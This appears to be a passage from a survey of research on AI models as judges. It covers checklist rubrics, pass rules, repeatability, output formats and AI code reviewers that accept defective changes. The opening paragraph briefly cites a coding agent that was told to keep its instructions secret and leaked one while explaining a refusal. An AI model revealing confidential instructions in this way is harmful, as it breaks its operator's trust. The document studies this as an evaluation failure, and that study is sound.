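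Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of mistake. In one, the judge accepts work that meets only part of a requirement. For example, a coding agent that was supposed to keep its instructions hidden rightly refused to paste a secret key, but revealed an instruction by explaining that a strict rule forbade it. The judge passed the response because of the refusal. In the other, the judge adds a condition that the requirement does not contain, such as particular wording.

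Repeating each question and taking the majority answer helped, especially on the coding records, but almost all of the gain came within the first three to five votes. Most of the remaining mistakes were ones the judge made consistently.

Asking several questions in one request saves money, since the judge reads the work only once. Lee and colleagues noticed no loss of quality when they did this with short texts. Peng and colleagues found small and mixed effects on research reports, but on coding records, all six models they tested became less accurate with four or five questions per request, often by ten points or more. The evidence for each answer may lie in a different part of a very long record, so a judge with five questions has to search for five things at once.

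### Repeating the same checklist

Splitting a verdict into separate questions does not make an AI judge's answers fully repeatable. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three AI judges a complete rubric for each of 106 pieces of work, then sent the same requests again. Of roughly 520 answers per judge, 13.8% changed for GPT-5.6 Luna, 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

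Yes-or-no answers may be steadier than graded ones. On chemistry answers and health advice, where every question was yes-or-no, the three judges changed about 7%, 4% and 7% of their answers. On essays by English learners, where they chose a level for each quality, they changed 18%, 12% and 17%. The materials also differed, so the answer format may not fully explain the difference. Even at 7%, a judge with a 20-question checklist would change one or two answers in a typical rerun. The share of yes answers might barely move, but a verdict close to the pass mark could change.

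Asking the questions one at a time instead of all together changed more answers than a rerun did. On the same pieces of work, agreement between the two set-ups was 9.5, 3.5 and 10.3 percentage points lower than agreement between identical runs. The two set-ups ran eight days apart, so a model update may explain part of the difference. Accuracy clearly changed in only 4 of 27 comparisons, and asking all the questions together raised it in two and lowered it in the other two. An operator who wants repeatable verdicts should keep both the questions and the number of questions per request the same.

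Different judges also made many of the same mistakes. On seven sets of material with mostly graded criteria, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch then looked at the most confident errors of Jev, a different kind of model that returns probabilities without an explanation. On those errors, the three AI judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if errors were independent.

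Peng and colleagues report much less overlap between the errors of three leading judges, about 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. If these figures are the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, the overlap would be only about 4% and 7% if the errors were independent, so these judges shared mistakes too. The overlap was probably lower because Peng and colleagues had removed ambiguous requirements and counted all errors instead of only the most confident ones.

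Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that human raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, such as how good an essay must be to earn the top level. AI judges that follow the same incomplete criteria would then differ from the human ratings in the same direction, and locking the checklist would preserve that error.

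## How checklist content and the pass rule set strictness

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* that when a checklist judge rejects too much good work, changing the model barely helps if the checklist includes unnecessary requirements. The pass rule also matters, because when every answer must be yes, a single bad question can cause sound work to fail.

### Security reports with planted flaws

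The researchers invented 12 cloud computing systems and wrote an inventory of each one's settings. Every inventory contained two planted security problems and several minor points that a report could leave out. In one system, anyone on the internet could read a folder of payroll files, and no log recorded who read them.

The test set had six reports on each system. Two were correct, and each of the other four had one flaw: it missed a planted problem, invented a problem, put a real problem in the wrong place or exaggerated the danger. That made 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the inventory and the report. A report passed only if every answer was yes.

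A researcher wrote one checklist by hand, with six questions per system. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the other from the inventory, with 12 questions per system. Both caught every flawed report, but their results on correct reports differed greatly.

| How the judge used the questions | Correct reports passed, hand-written | Correct reports passed, generated |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no checklist | 95.8% | 4.2% |
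| One paragraph, one overall verdict | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each question scored from 1 to 5 | 95.8% | 8.3% |

Replacing Sonnet with either of two other Claude models made little difference. The three judges passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports with the hand-written checklist and 0% to 4.2% with the generated one.

Nearly every generated question that failed a correct report checked for something the task didn't require. One question for the payroll system was whether the report recommended closing public access to the folder, so a report that described the problem accurately but gave no advice received a "no" on it.

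The content of the questions mattered more than their number. The first two hand-written questions caught 52% of flawed reports, the first four caught 74%, and all six caught 100%, while 95.8% of correct reports passed in each case. The four generated questions that Opus ranked as most important were enough to fail 79% of correct reports.

Judges with no checklist had the opposite fault of being too lenient. When the researchers asked only whether each report was correct, all three judges passed every correct report, but they also passed most of the reports that missed a planted problem. Sonnet passed all of them, Haiku 83% and Opus 75%.

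The comparison favours the hand-written questions because their author knew which problems were planted. Opus also had to write exactly 12 questions, which may have led it to add unnecessary ones. But that can't be the whole explanation, since a second generated checklist, with 4 to 10 questions per system, passed only 5.6% of correct reports in a larger version of the test.

Other research also finds problems with model-written criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study of 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised judges' accuracy by 27% on average. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) states that a criterion in code review may penalize a valid solution by requiring an implementation detail that the task leaves open.

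### Weaker effects on summaries, strong ones on answers

The security reports were synthetic, so Asgari and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two public datasets with human labels. They took 146 conversation summaries from SummEdits, half of them consistent with the conversation, and 160 answers and news summaries from RAGTruth, half of them faithful to their sources. Opus wrote ten general questions for each dataset, in order of importance.

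| Questions used | SummEdits: sound passed | SummEdits: flawed caught | RAGTruth: sound passed | RAGTruth: flawed caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| First 3 | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| First 6 | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| All 10 | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

On SummEdits, the checklist caught more of the flawed summaries but also failed more of the sound ones, a tradeoff an operator might accept. On RAGTruth, increasing the checklist from three questions to ten failed another 36% of the faithful responses but caught at most 4% more of the flawed ones.

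One RAGTruth checklist question ruled out any conclusion that the source did not directly support, and it was enough by itself to fail more than half of the 40 faithful answers. One failed answer explained that Oracle had two chief executives because its founder had stepped down and two people had replaced him. This was a small inference, and the human annotators had accepted it.

How the judge used the questions also mattered here, although it had not for the security reports. When Sonnet read the same ten questions as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict, it passed 75% of faithful responses instead of 41%, probably because it no longer failed a response over one doubtful inference. If so, much of the excess strictness came from the pass rule.

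### When the choice of judge matters

All the judges in these experiments were Claude models, which may read a question in similar ways. The evidence from other models is mixed, but most of the differences are much smaller than the gap between the two security checklists. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that, on a scale from 0 to 1, scores from judges using the same rubric differed by an average of 0.021 within a model family and 0.039 between a GPT and a Claude model. In *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B graded identical responses against lists of requirements, and changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points.

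Some judges are more lenient than others, even with explicit criteria. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares GPT-4o-mini, an older model, with a recent DeepSeek model. The researchers set aside a quarter of the responses because the two models disagreed on them, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases.

The choice of judge affects verdicts most when the rubric is a graded scale. Asgari and colleagues had their three judges rate the security reports from 1 to 5 on three general qualities, with only a 5 counting as a pass. Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 12 judges scored 977 essays from a Brazilian exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the harshest judge's average score was 219 points below the most lenient judge's.

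### The arithmetic of requiring every yes

Suppose a judge wrongly answers no to question *i* on a share *e*ᵢ of sound work. If the errors on different questions are independent, the share of sound work that passes all *k* questions is

$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_k)$$

If ten questions each wrongly fail 5% of sound work, multiplying their pass rates predicts that about 60% of sound work (0.95¹⁰) will pass all ten. An operator who examined the questions one at a time would find each one right on 95% of sound work. Asgari and colleagues checked this multiplication on 12 versions of their security checklists, and its predictions were within two percentage points of the actual share of correct reports that passed.

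A single criterion can cause most failures, even when it is reasonable. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to choose a restaurant that every guest could reach, afford and eat at, and to name the files behind the decision. In 531 attempts the agents chose the right restaurant 522 times, but only 152 met all nine criteria required to pass. Another 331 failed only because they did not name the required files. Without that criterion the pass rate would have been 91% instead of 29%. The criterion was fair because the user had asked for the files, but omitting them led to the same verdict as recommending a closed restaurant.

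A strict rule also makes verdicts less repeatable if the judge's mistakes are random. Suppose a checklist has ten questions, and each answer about a sound piece of work has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. If all ten answers must be yes, the work passes in 0.98¹⁰ = 81.7% of runs, and two runs return different verdicts 2 × 0.817 × 0.183 = 29.9% of the time. If the operator allows one no, the work passes in 98.4% of runs, and two runs disagree only 3.2% of the time.

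| Number of questions | Two runs disagree, every answer must be yes | Two runs disagree, one no allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.4% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 29.9% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 44.4% | 11.3% |

An error rate of 2% is realistic. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a judge answered each question three times, and on average 1.3% of its answers differed from the majority. Real errors cluster in close cases, so the table overstates how often clear cases change.

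### Looser pass rules

Allowing one "no" also lets through work with a single flaw. If only one of the ten questions covers the flaw and the error rate is again 2%, the work passes about 84% of the time when one "no" is allowed, compared with about 2% when every answer must be "yes".

In the security task, allowing one "no" answer raised the share of correct reports that passed the generated checklist from 5.6% to 69.4%, after three rounds of rewording had left it unchanged. But the hand-written checklist needed the strict rule. In the larger test, it caught five flawed reports for the payroll system, four of which failed on only one question and would have passed under the looser rule.

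Another option, which takes more computation, is to ask each question three times, take the majority answer and keep the strict rule. If the errors are random, two complete reviews of sound work would disagree about 2% of the time, and nearly every change with a single flaw would still fail. Majority voting does not correct consistent mistakes or remove questions that should not be on the list.

An operator can also treat some questions as more important than others. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of coding tasks, gives each criterion a weight and awards partial credit. Task writers can mark a criterion as a "blocker", which caps the score of any change that fails it. For the order page, a check for leaked passwords could be a blocker, while a slow page would lower the score by only a few points.

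If the operator sets no rule, the judge has to supply one. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes judges choosing between two answers when the rubric doesn't say how to resolve conflicts between its criteria. A judge may assume, for example, that safety matters more than brevity, and pick a winner without stating that assumption.

### Finding the questions that do the work

Before removing a question, an operator needs to know how many flaws it catches and how much sound work it fails. Asgari and colleagues divide each failure equally among the *n* questions answered no, so each receives 1/*n* of it, as credit if the work is flawed and as blame if it is sound. Simply counting a question's no answers would be misleading, because several questions may catch the same flaw.

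Suppose the shop reviews code with three questions. Question A asks whether the change keeps passwords out of log files. Question B asks whether it keeps text typed by customers separate from database commands. Question C asks whether every function has a comment, which the shop does not require.

| Code change | Correct verdict | Questions answered no | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | A | 1 |
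| 2 | Fail | A and B | 1/2 |
| 3 | Fail | A, B and C | 1/3 |
| 4 | Pass | C | 1 |

A gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 credits, B gets 0.83 and C gets 0.33. The credits add up to 3, the number of flawed changes caught. C also gets all the blame for the one sound change that failed.

The equal split comes from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. If the questions are added to an empty checklist in random order, the verdict on change 2 becomes "fail" as soon as either A or B is added. Each comes before the other half the time, so each gets half the credit.

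The shop should delete C, since change 4 would then pass and the checklist would still catch all three flawed changes. It should keep A, the only question that catches change 1. Deleting B would not alter any of these verdicts, but only because no change in the set has SQL injection as its only flaw, so a low score may mean that the test set lacks the right example. The operator has to recalculate the scores after each deletion.

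In the larger security test, one correct report failed because of the 72 hand-written questions, while 34 of 36 failed because of the 92 questions in the second generated checklist.

### How accuracy can hide excessive strictness

Developers often build test sets for judges by planting defects, so most of the items are flawed. If *f* is the flawed share, *P* the share of sound work that passes and *C* the share of flawed work that fails, the judge's accuracy is

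$$(1-f)P + fC$$

When *f* is close to 1, *P* has little effect. The table shows the formula applied to the two checklists' results in the larger security test. The hand-written checklist passed 97.2% of correct reports and caught 83.3% of flawed ones, while the generated checklist passed 5.6% and caught 98.6%.

| Flawed share of the test set | Hand-written | Generated | Fail everything |
|---|---|---|---|
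| 50% | 90% | 52% | 50% |
| 80% | 86% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

On a set where 90% of the items are flawed, the generated checklist looks better than the hand-written one, and a judge that rejects everything looks even better. The generated checklist would also look repeatable, as would a judge that passes everything. To avoid being misled, an operator can report *P* and *C* separately or average them.

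### What happens when a model revises its own checklist

A developer might ask a model to review a checklist for gaps and ambiguous wording. Asgari and colleagues tried this for four rounds, starting from two different checklists.

One was the hand-written checklist, and the other was the second generated checklist after Opus had revised it once using 36 reports labelled "pass" or "fail". Opus learned from the labels that advice was optional, so it removed the questions that required it. It also added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. The revised checklist passed 83% of correct reports overall, and 75% of those on the eight systems for which Opus had seen no labels.

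To test the open question, the researchers added to each inventory another real weakness that the models writing and revising the checklists never saw. A previously correct report that did not mention this weakness was now incomplete. The label-taught checklist caught all 12 of these unanticipated omissions, and the hand-written one caught none.

| Reviser | Hand-written: correct reports passed | Label-taught: unanticipated omissions caught |
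|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 97.2% | 100% |
| Opus, first run | 5.6% | 25.0% |
| Opus, second run | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Opus, number of questions fixed | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus, only deleting or merging | 100% | 100% |

The revisers made the hand-written checklist too strict, mainly by adding requirements for advice on fixing the problems. In its first run, Opus raised the number of these requirements from 1 to 13.

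Opus, Sonnet and Haiku made the label-taught checklist too lenient by removing or narrowing its open question. Opus deleted the question for nearly every system, and in one note called it "the vague completeness check". Sonnet replaced it with a list of expected items. For several systems, Haiku wrote the expected answer into the question, with an instruction to answer yes unless one particular item was missing.

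The open question can catch a problem that nobody listed because it names no particular problem, though this also makes it look vague. It was still repeatable in this test, where Sonnet and Opus each caught all 12 omissions with it and Haiku caught 11. However, the inventories were only a few lines long, and judges would probably agree less about "any other weakness" in a large program.

The credit scores show that the revisers chose poorly which questions to remove. Of the 186 questions they deleted across all the runs, 78 had each caught at least one flawed report that no other question caught, and only 2 had ever failed a correct report.

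Testing the checklist on examples from the same model did not help. In a separate experiment, the model wrote 72 test reports, each with an intended verdict, and the judge agreed with at least 71 of those verdicts in every round. Yet the checklist passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports. The model had included advice in the reports intended to pass, so its examples followed the same mistaken standard as its checklist questions.

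The drift also appeared on human-labelled data. After one round of revision by Opus, the share of sound work that passed fell from 78.4% to 54.9% on SummEdits and from 71.4% to 46.4% on RAGTruth. This may be because models flag faults in checklists too often. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) planted defects in expert-written rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect, if there was one. It was right 56.7% of the time overall, but judged only 18% of the undamaged rubrics sound.

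Asgari and colleagues got the best results by controlling each change separately. They froze the questions that came from people or from labelled examples, rejected new questions that failed a report labelled correct, and blocked the deletion of any question that caught a problem the others missed. This kept 9 of 10 drifting checklists within five points of their original quality. Unlike locking the whole checklist, it still allows improvements.

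### Missing and ambiguous questions

A checklist that omits a necessary question is too lenient. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, studied this problem using four tasks from company acquisitions, for which experts had written 58 to 73 criteria each. A language model generated several hundred candidate criteria per task that together covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria. When a program chose 60 of the candidates without access to the experts' list, coverage fell to 34.9%. When the list was used to choose the 60, coverage stayed at 87.6%.

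The program favoured candidates that resembled many others, so it could choose several versions of one requirement and miss a rare but important one. A checklist generated in a single request covered about 78% of the experts' criteria, so the low figure probably reflects this selection method more than a general limit on models. A language model also decided which criteria matched, and nobody checked its decisions.

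Some gaps in a checklist become visible only when people compare different attempts at the same task. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a "Total" column in one sheet of a workbook and no changes to the others. A checklist might include questions about whether the column exists, the totals are right and the other sheets are unmodified. One attempt uses formulas, and another pastes in fixed numbers that will be wrong as soon as someone edits the data. Both pass, because no question covers the difference. A third attempt restyles a heading on another sheet, and its verdict depends on whether the judge counts that as a modification.

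Their system compares attempts and revises the questions. On 259 spreadsheet tasks, its checklists passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, while checklists written from the task and the starting workbook passed 42.6%. The revision probably explains little of this difference, because the system also had information about how the correct workbook differed from the original, and its first drafts did about as well as the revised versions. Its verdicts were no more repeatable. Over three gradings of the same outputs, 9.1% of its verdicts changed, compared with 7.4% for the simpler checklists.

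Clearer wording seems to help a judge repeat its answers. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 answered each question about code changes five times. Its answers varied on 2 of 100 questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on 9 of 100 written by Qwen3-32B, a weaker model.

But clearer wording may not make judges agree more with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges apply the same rubrics and had a model rewrite the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. For news summaries, agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not improve. For medical conversations and chatbot replies, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

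## How the required output format changes the verdict

Even after the questions and the pass rule are settled, the output format an operator chooses can change the judge's verdict on the same code. The reviewer of the order page could return only "do not merge", explain its reasoning before or after the verdict, give a score, or fill in a form that software can read.

### A label alone or reasoning first

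A judge that returns only a label gives the same verdict on repeated runs more often than one that reasons first, but its verdicts also differ from those of the reasoning judge. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured both effects on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 coding and mathematics prompts that developers use to rank models. Each prompt came with two fixed answers, one from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini, and GPT-4.1 judged which was better.

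Yorke varied whether the judge reasoned before its verdict or returned only the label, whether it used Arena-Hard's usual criteria or criteria that put accuracy first, and whether its prompt included a sentence describing the task as coding assistance. Yorke ran each of the eight combinations twice, and the default (reasoning, usual criteria, no description) a third time, all on one day at temperature zero with a fixed version of the model.

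The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and chose one of five labels, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". Yorke turned the labels into numbers from −2 to 2 and averaged the two orders. A positive average counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie. The table shows the four setups without the coding description. The other four gave similar results.

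| Setup | Outcomes that changed on a rerun | Ties | Outcomes that differed from the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual criteria, reasoning first (default) | 21.2% | 18.5% | – |
| Usual criteria, label alone | 5.6% | 43.5% | 41.6% |
| Accuracy first, reasoning first | 19.3% | 21.1% | 26.9% |
| Accuracy first, label alone | 2.0% | 52.7% | 46.6% |

Some of the 41.6% is ordinary run-to-run variation. Rerunning the same setup changes 13.4% of verdicts, averaged across the two setups, which leaves 28.2 percentage points for the change of instructions. Most of the changed verdicts became ties (31.4% of prompts), while 6.2% stopped being ties and only 4.0% switched from one winner to the other.

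The overall score barely changed between runs, even though many individual verdicts did. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 in the three default runs. Between the first two, the verdicts on 105 prompts changed, but 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so the changes nearly cancelled out. The overall score is therefore stable enough for comparing two models, but the individual verdicts are not stable enough to use as training labels.

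Yorke's results show that repeatability improved, but they don't show whether accuracy did, because almost none of the prompts has a known correct verdict. A judge that called every pair a tie would always repeat its verdicts, and the label-only judge shifted somewhat toward calling ties.

Some of the extra ties may be right. Yorke could check the answers to four prompts. On three, both answers passed, yet in an earlier round of runs each model won under some setups and lost under others. On the fourth, a programming problem, a tie would be wrong because one program failed all three worked examples in the prompt and the other passed them all. The default judge decisively preferred the failing program in one run and reversed its verdict three months later.

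Under the usual criteria, the label-only setup also dropped the default judge's instructions to write its own answer to the prompt, compare both answers with it and correct any mistakes. The accuracy-first setups make a cleaner comparison because neither asks the judge for its own answer. There, too, the rerun rate fell sharply and ties more than doubled, so the missing reasoning probably explains much of the effect.

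### Why changes cluster near ties

Yorke used the third default run to measure how strongly the judge preferred one answer, then counted how often the outcome changed between the other two.

| Strength of preference (0 is a tie, 2 the maximum) | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

Suppose the judge sees no difference between two answers in one order but slightly prefers one when the order is reversed. The two labels average 0.5, which counts as a win, but moving one label by one step makes it a tie. An average of 2 would take four such steps to become a tie. Counting averages of 0.5 as ties lowered the rerun rate only to 19.3%, because it only moves the boundary between wins and ties.

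Judges that reason first have more chances to diverge between runs before they reach the label. Yorke also chose two models of nearly equal strength, so close pairs were common. A judge comparing a strong model with a weak one would probably change fewer verdicts.

### Reasoning before or after the verdict

When a judge has to check work step by step, reasoning first can greatly improve the verdict. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review code in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Each of the 114 designs had a correct version and a buggy version, confirmed by simulation. For each review, the model saw one version with its specification and filled in a form with a verdict, a confidence level and a reason.

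The default output format put the verdict before the reason. The alternative put the reason first and required the reviewer to trace the signals, operators and timing before deciding.

| Reviewer | Correct designs rejected, verdict first | Correct designs rejected, reason first | Buggy designs accepted, verdict first | Buggy designs accepted, reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 19.3% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
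| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 18.4% | 2.6% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 15.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 19.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| o4-mini | 15.8% | 10.5% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.9% | 17.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 12.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
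| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, extended thinking | 1.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |

This was the largest improvement Mahmud observed, but for some models part of it was a shift towards leniency. GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected 45 fewer correct designs but missed 8 more bugs. Llama's reduction in one kind of error was mostly offset by an increase in the other. Gemma's gain was the clearest, with 26 fewer false rejections and no increase in missed bugs. The strongest models' results barely changed, probably because these models already reason at length, several of them in hidden text before they start on the form.

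Mahmud then separated the order of the fields from the instruction to trace the logic, using GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma.

| Change to the default form | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reason first | +7.9 points |
| Instruction to trace the logic, verdict still first | −1.3 points |
| Both | +13.2 points |

A language model writes its answer in order, so reasoning that comes after the verdict cannot affect it. In 15 responses to the default form, a model gave a verdict and then gave reasoning that supported the opposite one. Gemma marked a circuit correct, then explained that it computed XOR when the specification asked for XNOR, its inverse. When the reason came first, the models got all 15 right. Majority voting over five runs did not help, because the reviewers' errors were mostly consistent. Longer instructions do not always help either. Mahmud cites work by Jin and Chen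 in which richer prompts could make models reject even more correct code.

Results from other tasks give less support to reasoning before the verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two small models check medical and scientific answers against yes-or-no criteria. As in Yorke's experiment, a verdict alone was the most repeatable format, but a verdict followed by a critique was the most accurate in five of eight settings. The researchers suggest that when the critique comes first, a weak judge may write a mistaken one and then follow it. The evidence is limited because the "correct" verdicts were the majority votes of three larger models. A critique written after the verdict cannot influence it, so any advantage over a verdict alone must come from the different instructions or from chance.

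Earlier researchers generally expected explanations to help, and the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) states that they lead to more accurate results. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) showed that the order of the reasons and the score could also change how strict a judge was. GPT-4 gave a set of flawed dialogues an average score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that one judge of short texts agreed more with people when it wrote the score first.

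Differences between tasks seem to explain much of the disagreement. A reviewer cannot tell whether a circuit is correct without working through it, but a judge may need little reasoning to rate a short text or compare an answer with a reference. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten reasoning models the correct answers to 600 difficult questions and asked them whether another model's answers were right. Lowering the judges' reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither their accuracy nor their leniency.

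### Scores and yes-or-no answers

Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges changed fewer yes-or-no answers than graded ones between runs. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that scores from 0 to 10 were more stable than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings. But Zhang and colleagues' measure gives partial credit for near misses. A score that moves from 7 to 8 counts as 90% agreement, while a verdict that moves from false to true counts as 0%. If the passing score is 8, the move from 7 to 8 also changes the verdict.

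Scores carry more information than true-or-false answers. A judge that answers only true or false gives many responses the same total, so a developer can't rank them. When Zhang and colleagues used the verdicts to train other models, scores gave better results than true-or-false answers in 10 of 16 comparisons, even though the scores were not consistently more accurate.

The choice of rating scale also affects how closely AI judges match human ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their judges rate the toxicity and sentiment of about 500 sentences each on four scales, converted the ratings to a range from 1 to 7 and compared them with human ratings. The average error was 0.44 points on the finer scales (0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100) and 0.55 on the coarser ones (1 to 7, and −3 to 3).

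On the scale from −3 to 3, judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because zero suggests "neutral". A judge that gives a harmless sentence a 0 places it halfway up the scale, which converts to a 4 out of 7. Longer instructions that explained each score reduced the error.

### Free text or fixed fields

Software that acts on a verdict has to extract it from the judge's answer, so operators often ask for JSON, a text format with named fields. They can also enforce the format with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break it.

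Suppose a judge has finished reasoning and would next write "fail" with probability 50%, "pass" with probability 30% and something unreadable with probability 20%. Blocking the unreadable answers raises "fail" to 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5% and "pass" to 37.5%. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the general result. If *P* is the probability of the correct answer and *Z*ₜ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step *t* on the way to it, enforcing the format changes *P* to

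$$\frac{P}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

*Z* never exceeds 1, so the probability of the correct answer cannot fall. The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and that the format permits the correct answer. A form that offers only "pass" and "fail" does not meet the last condition if the correct answer is "uncertain". In the example above, "fail" is still five-thirds as likely as "pass", so the gain comes entirely from fewer unreadable answers.

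In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned worse when answering in fixed formats such as JSON. The software company dottxt disputed this, arguing that the comparison was unfair. In the original study, fixed formats made no difference or helped on classification tasks. A plain pass-or-fail verdict resembles classification, but reviewing code also takes reasoning.

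Nguyen and colleagues tested open-weight models on mathematics and letter puzzles. When the prompt and the requested format were the same, enforcing the format generally did no harm and often helped. But models often did worse when they reasoned inside a JSON field than when they reasoned freely. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of four names, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% when it reasoned in a JSON field, and 92% when it reasoned in ordinary text and a larger model copied the answer into JSON. Its scores with the JSON field also varied widely with the wording of the prompt.

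*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking for JSON had little effect on three models, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), by contrast, detailed JSON instructions lowered GPT-4o mini's score on hard mathematics problems by 26 points, while the provider's built-in JSON mode lowered it by 9, a drop within the margin of error. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models may follow the required format perfectly and still get the answer wrong.

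None of these experiments measured judging, and the size of the effect depends on the model. It seems safest to let the judge reason in ordinary text and then fill in a short form. An operator can still require useful fields, such as the quoted evidence in RULERS, and can compare the judge's accuracy with and without an enforced format on work with known flaws.

### Deriving the verdict from the findings

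Even a reviewer that reasons first can describe a serious problem and then pass the work. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude 5.5 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku review 90 code changes that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard, based mainly on stronger tests. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The models could run the code, and they returned findings and feedback with each verdict.

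The reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. All three models accepted fewer wrong changes at high effort than at low. When Opus repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews, no verdict changed, so reasoning does not always make a judge inconsistent.

The Claude models accepted the change in every review where they did no reasoning before answering. Without reasoning, GPT-4.1 leaned towards ties on Arena-Hard and rejection on Verilog. A judge that answers immediately may default to a habitual answer, although the Claude models may also have skipped the reasoning because a change looked simple.

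The reviewers often accepted a wrong change after describing what was wrong with it:

| Did the review name the defect? | Change rejected | Change accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 146 | 111 |
| Partly | 23 | 64 |
| No | 36 | 115 |
| Total | 205 | 290 |

The AI judges named the defect in 257 of the 495 reviews of wrong changes (52%), but both named it and rejected the change in only 146 (29%).

An operator could close this gap by having a program decide the verdict. For each problem, the reviewer would record what goes wrong, how serious it is and which requirement it breaks. The program would then reject any change with a serious problem that breaks a requirement. If a review of the order page reported the leaked password as such a problem, the verdict could not be "merge".

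Shen and colleagues did not test a rule like this, but their counts suggest how much it might matter. In 163 of the 290 acceptances, the review raised a specific concern about how the code worked. If each of these had led to a rejection, the reviewers would have rejected 368 of the 495 (74%) instead of 205 (41%). It is unknown how many correct changes reviewers would also reject under such a rule, because the researchers did not count how often reviewers raised similar concerns about correct changes they accepted.

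Some of the acceptances may also have been reasonable. Reviewers had instructions to fail a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked, though Claude models made these classifications and no person checked them. In such cases, a reviewer could notice the behaviour, mention it and rightly accept the change. Under a rule based on findings, the reviewer would still decide whether each problem breaks a requirement, but that decision would be recorded.

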